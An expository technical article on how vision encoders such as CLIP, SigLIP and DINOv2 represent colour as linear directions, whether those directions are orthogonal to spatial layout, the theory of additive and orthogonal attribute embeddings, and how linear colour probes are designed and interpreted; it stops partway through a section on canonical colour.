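# Linear colour directions in vision encoders and their separation from spatial layout

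## What it means for colour to be a direction, and to be separate from layout

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each small square of the image. Classifiers, image search systems, robots and vision-language models (VLMs) work from those vectors instead of from pixels. A VLM is a language model that receives image tokens from a vision encoder through a learned projection. All these systems get their information about the image from the vectors, including which objects are in it, what colours they are and where they are.

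Interpretability researchers study what the numbers inside a neural network represent. They want to know how the same vectors hold information about both colour and layout, meaning where things are in the image. Colour may occupy a few fixed directions of its own, and an engineer may also be able to change it along those directions without disturbing the layout. The first can be true without the second, so the terms need exact definitions before an experiment can test either claim.

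### From pixels to patch tokens

Most current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which cuts an image into squares and processes them as a language model processes words. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide yields N = HW/P² squares of side P. A 224 by 224 image cut into squares of side 16 gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 squares. Each square holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, and a learned matrix maps these to the vector that enters the network. In ViT-Base that vector happens to have 768 numbers too; the larger models use 1,024 or 1,280.

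A patch token is the vector an encoder produces for one such square, and the feature tensor is the grid of patch tokens for one image, with dimensions height × width × channels. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) gives its size for a base-sized encoder as 14 × 14 × 768, or 150,528 numbers, the same as the number of values in the 224 × 224 × 3 image. An encoder of this size therefore has enough room to keep colour, and whether it does depends on what its training rewards.

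The same matrix produces the vector for every square, so the vectors don't encode where their squares were. The network therefore adds to each one a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. Before training, these embeddings hold no information about rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby places have similar embeddings, as do places in the same row or column. Because the network adds position to content instead of appending it, both use the same 768 numbers, and the architecture reserves none of them for either.

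The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-Base. One part of each layer processes each token separately, and the other, self-attention, mixes them. Self-attention multiplies each token by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these to compute a weighted sum of the values. It multiplies this sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token. Several such "heads" run in parallel. In the trained models, some heads spread their weights over most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stayed local, and the average attention distance grew with depth. The token for a patch of grey pavement may therefore hold some information about the red of the car next to it, so "the colour at this position"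 is less clearly defined in a feature tensor than in an image.

Encoders with this architecture differ mainly in their training objective:

- CLIP and SigLIP are language-supervised encoders, which learn to match images with text. Training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. SigLIP does so with a sigmoid loss, which scores each image-caption pair by itself as a match or a mismatch.
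- DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained on a curated collection of images, uses no text. As *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the objective, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output across altered views of an image, and to predict the teacher's output for patches that the training procedure has masked.
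- MAE, the masked autoencoder of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, learns to reconstruct the missing pixels of an image after the removal of about 75% of its patches.
- A supervised ViT, the original form, learns to predict the class label that people have given an image.

Of these objectives, only MAE's directly penalises wrong colours. The others reward encoding colour only to the extent that it helps with captions, teacher outputs or labels, so a finding about one family of encoders may not apply to another.

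### Directions, subspaces and the linear representation hypothesis

A token is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1, and a token's value along the direction is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two directions are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their dot product is 0. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding a few chosen directions, such as the plane spanned by two directions. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It rotates or reflects the space and preserves all lengths and dot products. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on frozen features to predict a property. For example, a probe for "red" amounts to a direction and a threshold.

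The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal vectors. The strong form applies to all the features a network uses, and the weak form applies to only some of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that nobody can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that it didn't cover the feature in a counterexample. They ask researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data for every such claim. The word "linear" is also used loosely. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah ties it to two properties, that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature represents a change in its strength. Under this definition, a feature can have more than one dimension.

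Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe that reads colour from a layer shows that the layer encodes colour linearly. To show that the model's later computation relies on this information, an experimenter has to change the representation and observe a corresponding change in the output.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to this hypothesis for vision in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They began with a strict version of the hypothesis for DINOv2, in which each token is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set of nearly orthogonal ones. They fitted a set of 32,000 directions, with at most eight active per token, which accounted for over 88% of the variance in the tokens. However, the directions overlapped more than the strict version allows, and they now propose that a token is a sum of blends between landmarks, such as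 a rabbit among animals or brown among colours. A colour would then be a bounded region near a landmark. The two accounts should predict different results for large edits. Moving a token a long way towards brown would keep it brown if brown is a direction, but would take it outside the brown region if the newer account is right.

### Why hue needs two dimensions

Digital images store a colour as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Hue-saturation-lightness (HSL) arranges colours in a double cone. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) describes hue as an angle, saturation as the distance from the centre and lightness as the position along the axis. CIELAB, a standard of the International Commission on Illumination, also has a lightness axis, plus one axis from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its designers spaced the colours so that equal distances correspond to roughly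 equal differences as people see them. All three systems use three numbers, and in each, hue runs in a circle from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red.

Because hue is circular, a single direction cannot represent it continuously and still distinguish every hue. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows that an angle written as one number between 0 and 2π jumps where the circle closes, while the pair (cos θ, sin θ) does not. If hue were written as one number in this way, two nearly identical reds would land at opposite ends of the range. More generally, let g(θ) be a token's value along any direction when the object has hue θ, and suppose that g is continuous. The difference g(θ) − g(θ + 180°) reverses its sign when θ increases by 180°, so it must be zero at some hue in between. That hue and its opposite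 have the same value along the direction, so a probe that uses only this direction cannot tell them apart.

Hue also needs at least two dimensions if edits to it must be linear. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) describe a grid world with one object that can change position and move in steps around a circle of hues. They allow a colour subspace with a single hue dimension, but one dimension is not enough if every hue step must be a linear operation. Linear operations on the real line multiply by a constant, and only 1 and −1 return a value to its start after a full cycle, so a line can represent at most two hues. In a plane, each step is an ordinary rotation.

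Let **a** and **b** be perpendicular directions, and let the colour part of a token be r(cos θ **a** + sin θ **b**), where r is saturation, θ is hue, and red has θ = 0. The "red direction" is **a**, and a token's value along it is r cos θ. This value does not determine the colour, because it is 0.5 for both a fully saturated yellow, 60° away from red, and a half-saturated red. "A colour direction" therefore usually means a direction within a small colour subspace, the set of directions along which features change when only colour changes. This subspace needs at least two dimensions for hue, and lightness adds a third.

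In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a test for whether such a group of dimensions forms one feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle of hues is irreducible because the sine must be 0 whenever the cosine is 1. They found such circles for weekdays and months in language models, and *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a warped circle for hue.

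### Three tests of separation

Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled when it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of change, such as a change of colour, affects only its own subspace. For trained encoders, "disentangled" can mean any of three claims, which need different tests.

One claim is that the same colour operation works at every position. The operation is a token-wise operator, which applies the same matrix to each patch token separately. Allakhverdov and colleagues, for example, fitted one to the swap of an image's red and blue channels. An experimenter can test the claim by fitting the matrix on tokens from some positions and measuring its error at others. The claim fails if the error rises at the new positions, or if matrices fitted separately for the corner and the centre do clearly better than a shared one. There is reason to expect some failure,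 because attention mixes information from a token's surroundings into it.

Disentangled can also mean that the colour subspace is orthogonal to the position subspace, the set of directions from which a token's row and column can be read linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the word in this sense. Engels and colleagues define a graded version, in which two subspaces are δ-orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value. A large dot product between a colour direction and a position direction would count against the claim of disentanglement, but a small one is weak support unless it is smaller than expected by chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in absolute value. The choice of images also matters. *On Color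 Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) criticises colour studies that rely on flat, single-colour images, which locate the colours but do not show how the encoder combines them with the spatial content of real images.

The third claim is that a colour edit has no effect on layout. To test this, an experimenter edits the features, checks that the colour changed, and then measures whether object outlines, predicted locations or a model's answers about left and right also changed. If they changed more than they do under random edits of the same size, the claim is refuted. But a token-wise operator cannot move content from one position to another, so an object staying in place after such an edit is weak evidence that the encoder separates colour from position.

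### A token with three parts

At the input to the network, a token is exactly the sum of a colour part, a shape part and a position part. The pixels in a square equal their average colour plus a remaining pattern. The learned matrix is linear, so it maps these two parts separately, and the position embedding is then added to the result. The average colour is three numbers, so changing it can move the token within at most three dimensions, which are the same at every position. Deeper in the network, after attention and nonlinear steps, treating a token as this sum is an idealisation.

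Besides the colour plane of **a** and **b**, suppose there is a shape direction **s** perpendicular to that plane and a position direction **p** along which the token's value should give the column. A red object in column 5 might have the token 2**a** + 3**s** + 5**p**. Turning the hue by 120° to green replaces 2**a** with −1**a** + 1.73**b**. If **p** is perpendicular to the other three directions, only the two colour values change. Alternatively, **p** could lean towards red, so that its dot product with **a** is 0.6, while staying perpendicular to **b** and **s**.

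| Dot product with | Orthogonal, red | Orthogonal, green | Overlapping, red | Overlapping, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** (red) | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| **b** | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| **s** (shape) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **p** (column) | 5 | 5 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

In the overlapping case, the repainted object appears to have moved from column 6.2 to column 4.4, although its position part has not changed. The value for red is also wrong, because objects further to the right score as redder.

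A linear probe can avoid this problem by using the vector **p** − 0.6**a**, which is perpendicular to the colour plane. Its dot product with the token is 3.2 for both the red object and the green one, and dividing by 0.64 gives the correct column, 5. A regression on objects of many colours would find this vector. Data from red objects alone would not rule out **p**, and a probe that used **p** would give the wrong column for green objects. The orthogonality test is easy to misread because probe weights for position can be perpendicular to the colour plane even when the position part of the token has a component in that plane. Detecting this component requires comparing the directions in which tokens change when an object moves with those in which they change when its colour changes.

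The overlapping token also passes the test of a uniform operation, because one matrix recolours the object correctly in every column. This matrix rotates **a** and **b** by 120° and leaves **s** and **p** unchanged. It is not orthogonal, because it changes the dot product between the red direction and **p** from 0.6 to −0.3. An orthogonal matrix could do the same only if the position part were perpendicular to every change the matrix makes. So if an orthogonal operator fits as well as an unrestricted one, its fit is evidence about the angles between colour and position, which the fit of an unrestricted matrix cannot provide.

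A colour direction can be estimated badly even when the colour and position parts are perfectly orthogonal. Suppose someone computes a concept vector, a direction taken to stand for a concept such as "red", by subtracting the average token of green objects from that of red ones, and the red objects sit on average two columns further to the right. The difference then contains 2**p** as well as the colour, so adding it to a green object's token turns green into red but also shifts the column value by 2. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this contamination by factors that occur together in the data. Using pairs of images that differ only in colour avoids it, because the position part cancels within each pair.

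## Theoretical reasons to expect linear and orthogonal attributes

A token is exactly the sum of a colour part, a shape part and a position part only at the input to the network. Training might still produce such sums in an encoder's output, because they help simple classifiers recognise combinations of attributes missing from their training data, such as a purple banana. Two theoretical papers derive additive structure from different assumptions, and one also derives orthogonality. Both study embeddings, meaning a single vector for a whole image or text, not the grid of patch tokens.

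### Embeddings as sums of attribute vectors

Linear factorisation means that the embedding of a combination is a sum of one vector per attribute value. For an image with colour c and shape s,

z(c, s) = u(c) + v(s).

If each embedding is a sum of one vector per attribute value, nk vectors are enough to represent all nᵏ combinations of k attributes with n values each. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) shows that embeddings factorise in this way if and only if the difference between any two of them does not depend on the attribute values they share. Changing red to green must therefore add the same vector to the embedding of a circle as to that of a square.

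With two colours and two shapes, this makes the four embeddings the corners of a parallelogram, so any three of them determine the fourth:

z(green, square) = z(green, circle) + z(red, square) − z(red, circle).

Suppose the red circle is at (2, 1), the red square at (2, 4) and the green circle at (−1, 1). The predicted green square is at (−1, 4). If the encoder puts it at (−0.6, 4.3), the error is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. Changing the red circle to green moves the embedding by 3, so the error is a sixth of that distance.

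The vectors u and v are not unique, because adding any vector to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every sum the same. Trager and colleagues make them unique by writing each embedding as an overall mean plus vectors that average to zero within each attribute. They also prove that averaging gives the closest additive approximation, so the vector for red is the mean of all red embeddings minus the overall mean. In the example, this fit leaves an error of 0.125 at each corner and accounts for more than 99% of the variance. Predicting the fourth embedding from the other three gives an error four times as large, so a good fit to a complete set of combinations can overstate how well an encoder would generalise to a missing one.

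### The probabilistic argument for CLIP

CLIP scores a text against an image by the dot product of their embeddings, and its training treats this score as a log-probability, up to a constant. If each text's embedding is a colour vector plus an object vector, the score is a sum of two terms and the probability is a product of two factors. Colour and object are then conditionally independent given the image, so for a given image, learning which object word fits would not change the probabilities of the colour words. Trager and colleagues prove that, conversely, if the attributes are conditionally independent given any image and the image embeddings span the whole space, the text embeddings must be such sums. The result depends on the dot-product form of the model and does not restrict the angle between colour vectors and object vectors.

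Strict independence probably does not hold for every phrase, since "green house" can mean something other than a house painted green. A weaker condition is enough for classification. If the most probable colour word for an image is the same whichever object word accompanies it, and likewise for objects, the additive approximations give the same labels as the original embeddings.

Trager and colleagues tested such approximations in a large CLIP model. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects labelled with adjective-noun pairs, they replaced 28,175 caption embeddings with 360 averaged vectors, and accuracy on the pairs rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. For colour, they averaged text representations over five colours and four objects, and gave sums of the averaged vectors to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The sum for "green" and "house"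 produced green houses, whereas in the ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected the meaning of "green". These results are about text embeddings, which may be similar partly because the captions share a word. Two images of red objects need not share anything so simple, so image embeddings require a separate argument.

### From reliable classifiers to orthogonal attributes

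In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect linear and orthogonal attributes. They ask what a fixed image encoder's embeddings must look like if linear classifiers trained on some combinations of attributes work on all combinations. This setting covers linear probes and CLIP's zero-shot classification, which uses text embeddings as the classifier's weights.

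There is one classifier per attribute, and a rule states which sets of combinations may serve as training data. The paper places three conditions on the classifiers:

- **Divisibility.** Every combination has a region of the embedding space that the classifiers assign to it.
- **Transferability.** Classifiers trained on any permitted set are correct on every combination. This implies divisibility.
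- **Stability.** Classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

Proposition 1 applies to attributes with two values each and to classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. With k attributes, the permitted sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or all sets made of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. If the three conditions hold, the embeddings factorise, and each attribute's difference vector is orthogonal to every other attribute's. With two colours and two shapes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, and the four embeddings form a rectangle under the three conditions. The proof for this case has four steps.

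1. By transferability, a straight boundary separates red from green. Gradient descent on such data converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Its weight vector **w** is parallel to the shortest segment between the two classes. The proof uses this limit in place of the trained classifier, scaled so that the nearest examples score +1 (red) and −1 (green). This step relies on the training method.
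2. By stability, every permitted training set gives the same **w** and the same threshold.
3. In the set of green circle, red circle and red square, the green circle is the only green example, so it must be one of the nearest examples and score −1. Each of the four combinations is the only example of its colour in some permitted set. Since the classifier is always the same, both red combinations score +1 and both green ones −1. Shape has no effect on the colour score, so **w** is perpendicular to the change from circle to square. This step needs a rule that permits enough different training sets.
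4. In that same set, the shortest segment runs from the green circle to a point on the line between the red circle and the red square. In the set where the red circle is the only red example, it runs to the red circle from a point on the line between the green circle and the green square. Both segments, taken from green to red, are the same vector, 2**w**/‖**w**‖². If the first ended part of the way towards the red square, it would raise the shape classifier's score for "square", while the second could only lower that score or leave it unchanged. Both must therefore run from green circle to red circle. The same argument applies to the squares, so the colour change is the same vector for both shapes, which is factorisation. It is also parallel to **w**, and hence perpendicular to the shape change.

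Stability is the least realistic of these assumptions, and the result fails without it. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that linear classifiers label perfectly, although the best additive fit explains only 32% of the variance. This is possible because an embedding can move within its decision region without changing its label. *Beyond Decodability*, an earlier workshop paper, reports a similar gap in models trained from scratch. Their features often supported accurate linear decoding but lacked additive structure, which arose only with highly diverse training data. A successful colour probe is therefore weak evidence that colour adds the same vector to every object's embedding.

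The converse of Proposition 1 also holds. With two values per attribute and the same training method, additive and orthogonal embeddings guarantee transferability and stability. Every permitted set contains at least one pair of combinations that differ only in colour. Because the attributes are orthogonal, the distance within such a pair is, by Pythagoras' theorem, the shortest possible distance between the two colour classes. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the pure colour direction.

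Additive embeddings that are not orthogonal lack this guarantee. Suppose the green circle is at (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the green square at (−2, 1) and the red square at (−1, 1). These points form a parallelogram, and the sum x + 2y separates the colours, since it is 0 for both green objects and 1 for both red ones. But a maximum-margin classifier trained on the first three points uses x alone, with a threshold of 0.5, so it labels the red square green. An engineer who knew that the embeddings were additive could work out the fourth point and build a correct classifier. Uselis and colleagues prove more generally that, for k attributes with n values each, 1 + k(n − 1) suitably chosen combinations are enough to recover the attribute vectors. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 19 combinations out of 100. Ordinary training may not find the classifier that these vectors make possible,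 so the case for orthogonality depends on how people train classifiers as well as on what the embeddings contain.

These guarantees for classification do not carry over to a network that has to draw the new combination. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang et al., 2025) found that disentangled inputs alone were not enough for this task. The networks generalised robustly when they could represent the separate factors directly in the output space. A decoder that reconstructs images from edited features may therefore fail on an unusual combination of colour and object, even if the encoder separates the two perfectly.

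Real encoders also do not meet the conditions of Proposition 1, because classifiers trained on their embeddings make mistakes on new combinations. The theorem does not cover a classifier that is right 95% of the time, and it gives no bound on how far that model's embeddings may be from a rectangle. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work. The theorem also does not explain how an encoder would come to have this geometry. In a separate simulation, Uselis and colleagues optimised embeddings and classifiers together under standard losses, without explicit pressure to generalise. The additive fit explained at least 70% of the variance in most settings, and attributes became closer to orthogonal as their number grew. This suggests that ordinary classification training pushes embeddings towards the predicted geometry, though the simulation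 had no images or encoder network.

### How many dimensions the attributes need

An encoder has to fit all its attributes into a limited number of dimensions. Proposition 2 states that if linear classifiers identify every value of k attributes in every combination, the embedding needs at least k dimensions. This result assumes nothing about training or stability. Take two values of each attribute. Each attribute then has one flat boundary, and together the k boundaries must separate 2ᵏ combinations. In d dimensions, k flat boundaries create at most

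C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from k. The sum is smaller than 2ᵏ whenever d is less than k. Three straight lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three attributes with two values each have eight combinations.

The bound does not depend on the number of values per attribute. Ten colours can lie at ten points along a line, and ten linear scores can identify each of them if the prediction is the colour with the largest score. This does not conflict with the need for two dimensions of hue, since a classifier only has to name the colour. If each classifier must instead give one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch, the minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1), or 55 dimensions for six attributes of ten values.

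The encoders in these studies have at least 384 dimensions, which is more than enough for the few attributes in any test dataset. The bound would matter only for the much larger number of properties of natural images. If that number approaches the number of dimensions, each attribute is limited to very few dimensions, and its values lie nearly on a line. The number of dimensions alone therefore cannot show whether an encoder represents hue as a circle.

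### Why good readout does not identify the axes

Even if embeddings form a perfect rectangle, its sides need not align with the vector's coordinates. Suppose an image has a value of 3 on a colour coordinate and 1 on a shape coordinate. Rotating the two axes by 45° changes these values to about 2.83 and −1.41, and each new coordinate mixes colour with shape. A linear probe can still recover the colour value exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first and dividing by √2.

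Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give the general argument about autoencoders, networks that compress a vector into a code and then reconstruct it. Let the columns of a matrix W span the subspace that a linear autoencoder keeps, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix. Replacing W with WQ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. The code changes from **z** to Qᵀ**z**, and a probe with weights Qᵀ**a** on the new code gives the same output as a probe with weights **a** on the old one. Q can therefore spread colour from one clean coordinate over all the coordinates without changing the reconstruction error or the accuracy of a probe on the full code.

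Their experiments on language models include a case of this kind. They repeatedly trained a small model on its own output and adapted a sparse autoencoder to each new version. A sparse autoencoder describes each vector with a few active features. Adapting it largely restored the quality of its reconstructions. Probes that used all the features also recovered, but probes that used only the few most useful features did not.

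A rotation preserves the angle between the change from red to green and the change from circle to square, so orthogonality between attributes is meaningful even when the axes are arbitrary. An invertible linear map that stretches the space can change this angle, but linear probes can compensate for it just as they can for a rotation. Such a map could turn the parallelogram in the earlier example into a rectangle without removing any information that a linear probe can recover. An experimenter therefore can't infer the angle between colour and shape from a probe's accuracy, and has to measure it directly in the encoder's original space.

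### Additivity and orthogonality in pretrained encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured both properties in encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Their three main datasets contain every combination of the chosen attributes, and two of them vary colour:

| Dataset | Images | Attributes (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 180,000 | colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) |
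| MPI3D | 64,800 | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal axis (10), vertical axis (10) |
| PUG-Animal | 39,168 | background (64), animal (68), size (3), texture (3) |

To measure additivity, they trained linear probes for all the attributes and kept only the part of each embedding in the span of the probe weights. They then whitened this part, rescaling it so that every direction had equal variance, and fitted one averaged vector per attribute value. Without whitening, one dominant attribute can make any embedding look additive. In their illustration, the fit explained a fraction R² = 0.991 of the variance in an embedding with no information about its second attribute. Whitening reduced R² to 0.564.

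The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. A sum of attribute vectors therefore leaves roughly half of the whitened variance unexplained, even in the part of the embedding chosen because attributes can be decoded from it with linear probes. This unexplained variance was spread over many directions, so no single missing term, such as one interaction between colour and shape, would account for most of it.

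Encoders with higher R² also classified unseen combinations more accurately, with probes trained on 10% of the combinations. The relation held for many other training fractions, though it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D where accuracy was near its maximum. This agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation across models. Both scores also depend on the same probes, so an encoder whose attributes are hard to probe could score badly on both for that reason alone.

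The test for orthogonality used the absolute cosine between attribute vectors in the original space, after subtracting each attribute's mean. The average was 0.09 to 0.12 between different attributes and 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same attribute. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84°. An encoder with random weights averaged 0.32 between attributes, or about 71°, so training brings attributes closer to perpendicular. The pretrained averages between attributes are still two to three times the 0.04 typical of random directions in 768 dimensions. Because these averages pool all pairs of attributes, colour could still overlap much more with one particular attribute, such as vertical position.

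Uselis and colleagues plot DINOv3 embeddings of dSprites images along their main directions of variation, with shape and vertical position held fixed. Horizontal position, size and colour (from orange to blue) each change along a nearly constant direction, and the points form a grid. The theory predicts this pattern for colour and position together, and it appears here in an encoder trained without text. However, each image contains only one flat shape, and a range from orange to blue does not test whether hue forms a closed circle. The position plotted is also that of the only object, encoded in a single vector for the whole image. In a feature tensor, each patch token has its own position regardless of what the image contains, and neither theorem covers the angle between the directions for patch position and colour.

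## Linear probes: what colour information can be read from frozen encoders

A linear probe's accuracy measures how much colour information can be read linearly from an encoder's features. In a photograph, that information can come from an object's surface colour, which is its colour in the image, or from its canonical colour, which is the colour typical of its kind, such as yellow for bananas. The two usually agree, so a probe that correctly labels a banana yellow may rely on the yellow pixels or on the banana's shape.

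### Training and testing a colour probe

A colour probe is usually a logistic regression, which an experimenter fits to the stored features of labelled images. For features **z**, it gives colour k the probability

p(k) = exp(**w**ₖ · **z** + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ · **z** + bⱼ),

where each colour has a weight vector **w** and a constant b. With ten colours and 768 channels, there are 10 × 769 = 7,690 numbers to fit. Adding the same vector to all ten weight vectors would leave every probability unchanged, so only the differences between them affect the predictions. The choice between red and green, for example, depends on the red weights minus the green weights. The "red direction" of such a probe therefore depends on which other colours the experimenter included.

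Many studies average the patch tokens of an image before fitting the probe. A linear probe's score on the average token equals the average of its scores on the individual tokens, so accuracy on averaged tokens gives no evidence of where in the image the encoder stores colour.

The choice of test images matters as much as the choice of probe. If photographs of bananas appear in both the training set and the test set, the probe can learn to detect bananas and label them yellow. It will then be right about new photographs of bananas even if the features contain no colour information. This can work for hundreds of object classes at once, because a linear classifier in 768 dimensions can separate up to 769 points in general position into any two groups. Splitting the data by object class prevents this. All the banana photographs go into either the training set or the test set, so the probe has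 to predict colour for kinds of object it was not trained on.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation in an early language model, ELMo. They gave each word a random part-of-speech tag, the same in every sentence, and trained probes to predict these tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

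A control task for colour would assign each object class a random colour. A probe could do well on this task by recognising objects if the training and test images came from the same classes. It could do no better than chance if the data were split by class, so that split already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising a colour for each class.

Other early work questioned control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes their assumption that features cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels. The objection applies to colour too, because if an encoder represents object identity, a probe can easily predict a colour assigned at random to each class. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the features, which accounts for both a probe's accuracy and the effort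 needed to reach it. Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when it is low, they cannot tell whether a probe has relied on spurious features.

None of these controls shows that a model uses the colour information. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) constructs an example by adding a colour histogram to an image classifier's features as extra coordinates. The classifier's final layer does not use these coordinates, so its predictions stay the same. Changing an image's colours now shifts the features further, by an extra 0.135 on one image dataset and 0.154 on another. A probe could read colour from these unused coordinates, so a probe can classify colours perfectly and still supply a direction that fails to steer a model.

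### Surface colour in DINOv2 features

Colouring objects at random separates surface colour from object identity. In *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, Bianco (2025) randomly gave each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset one of ten colours, so its shape gave no clue to its colour label. In one version, the colours were as far apart as possible, with a minimum distance of 34 ΔE, the unit of distance in the CIELAB colour space. In another, they lay on a circle of hues with equal lightness, initially 15 ΔE apart. Bianco then reduced the saturation to bring them progressively closer.

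Bianco compared DINOv2 with supervised ViTs by fitting linear probes to the class token, an extra vector that the encoder produces to summarise the whole image. A further test used photographs of vehicles in 15 colours.

| Encoder | Digits, 34 ΔE | Hue circle, 15 ΔE | Hue circle, 3 ΔE | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 48.2% | 71.9% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.6% | 78.8% |
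| DINOv2-B | 96.2% | 93.7% | 56.1% | 46.1% |
| DINOv2-L | 96.4% | 92.1% | 62.6% | 41.6% |
| DINOv2-g (largest) | 96.2% | 96.0% | 76.7% | 42.0% |

Chance accuracy on the digits is about 10%, so DINOv2's features clearly contain surface colour, including fairly fine differences in hue. Colour is much harder to read from these features on photographs of vehicles, where lighting and background vary. DINOv2 also did worse than supervised ViTs on the colours of fashion products and of skin in cartoon faces. Probes on its features could identify the foreground and background colours in simple images of polygons.

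The encoders ranked differently on tasks that label each region of an image. Bianco applied the same linear classifier to every patch token, and DINOv2 usually found skin and shadows more accurately than the supervised ViTs. For skin, DINOv2-B had an F1 score (which penalises both missed regions and false alarms) of 73.2%, compared with 61.3% for the supervised ViT-B. Bianco concludes that DINOv2 captures robust local colour features. However, faces and hands have recognisable shapes, so a classifier can find skin without using its colour. These tasks are weaker evidence about colour than the randomly coloured digits.

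Bianco also compared how each neuron (one coordinate of the features) responded to coloured digits and to grey versions of them. A neuron counted as colour-selective if its response to the grey versions was less than a quarter of its response to the coloured ones. On average, about 10% of DINOv2's neurons were colour-selective, compared with 26% in the supervised ViTs.

A simple transformation of DINOv2's frozen features then raised the accuracy of new probes. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 58.8% for DINOv2-B on the vehicles, and from 46.0% to 71.2% for DINOv2-g on cartoon skin. The transformation is reversible and uses only the original features, so those features already held colour information that the first probes did not recover. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the features lack colour information.

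Bianco attributes the gain to greater colour selectivity, but the formula makes this doubtful. It leaves the activations of colour-selective neurons unchanged and takes the square root of the absolute values of the others. No entry in a vector of length 1 is larger than 1, so the square root strengthens the neurons that respond least to colour, turning 0.04 into 0.2, for example. The gain may instead come from the probes training better on larger inputs.

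### Canonical colour in grey photographs

Removing colour from the image is another way to separate the two sources of information. If a probe still predicts yellow for a grey banana, it must rely on something other than surface colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) ran this test on 708 object classes, including 50 Pokémon characters. Each class had one of ten canonical colours and up to five photographs. The colour labels came from an existing dataset and from Wikidata, a public database. Always answering "white", the most common label, would be right for 13.98% of the classes.

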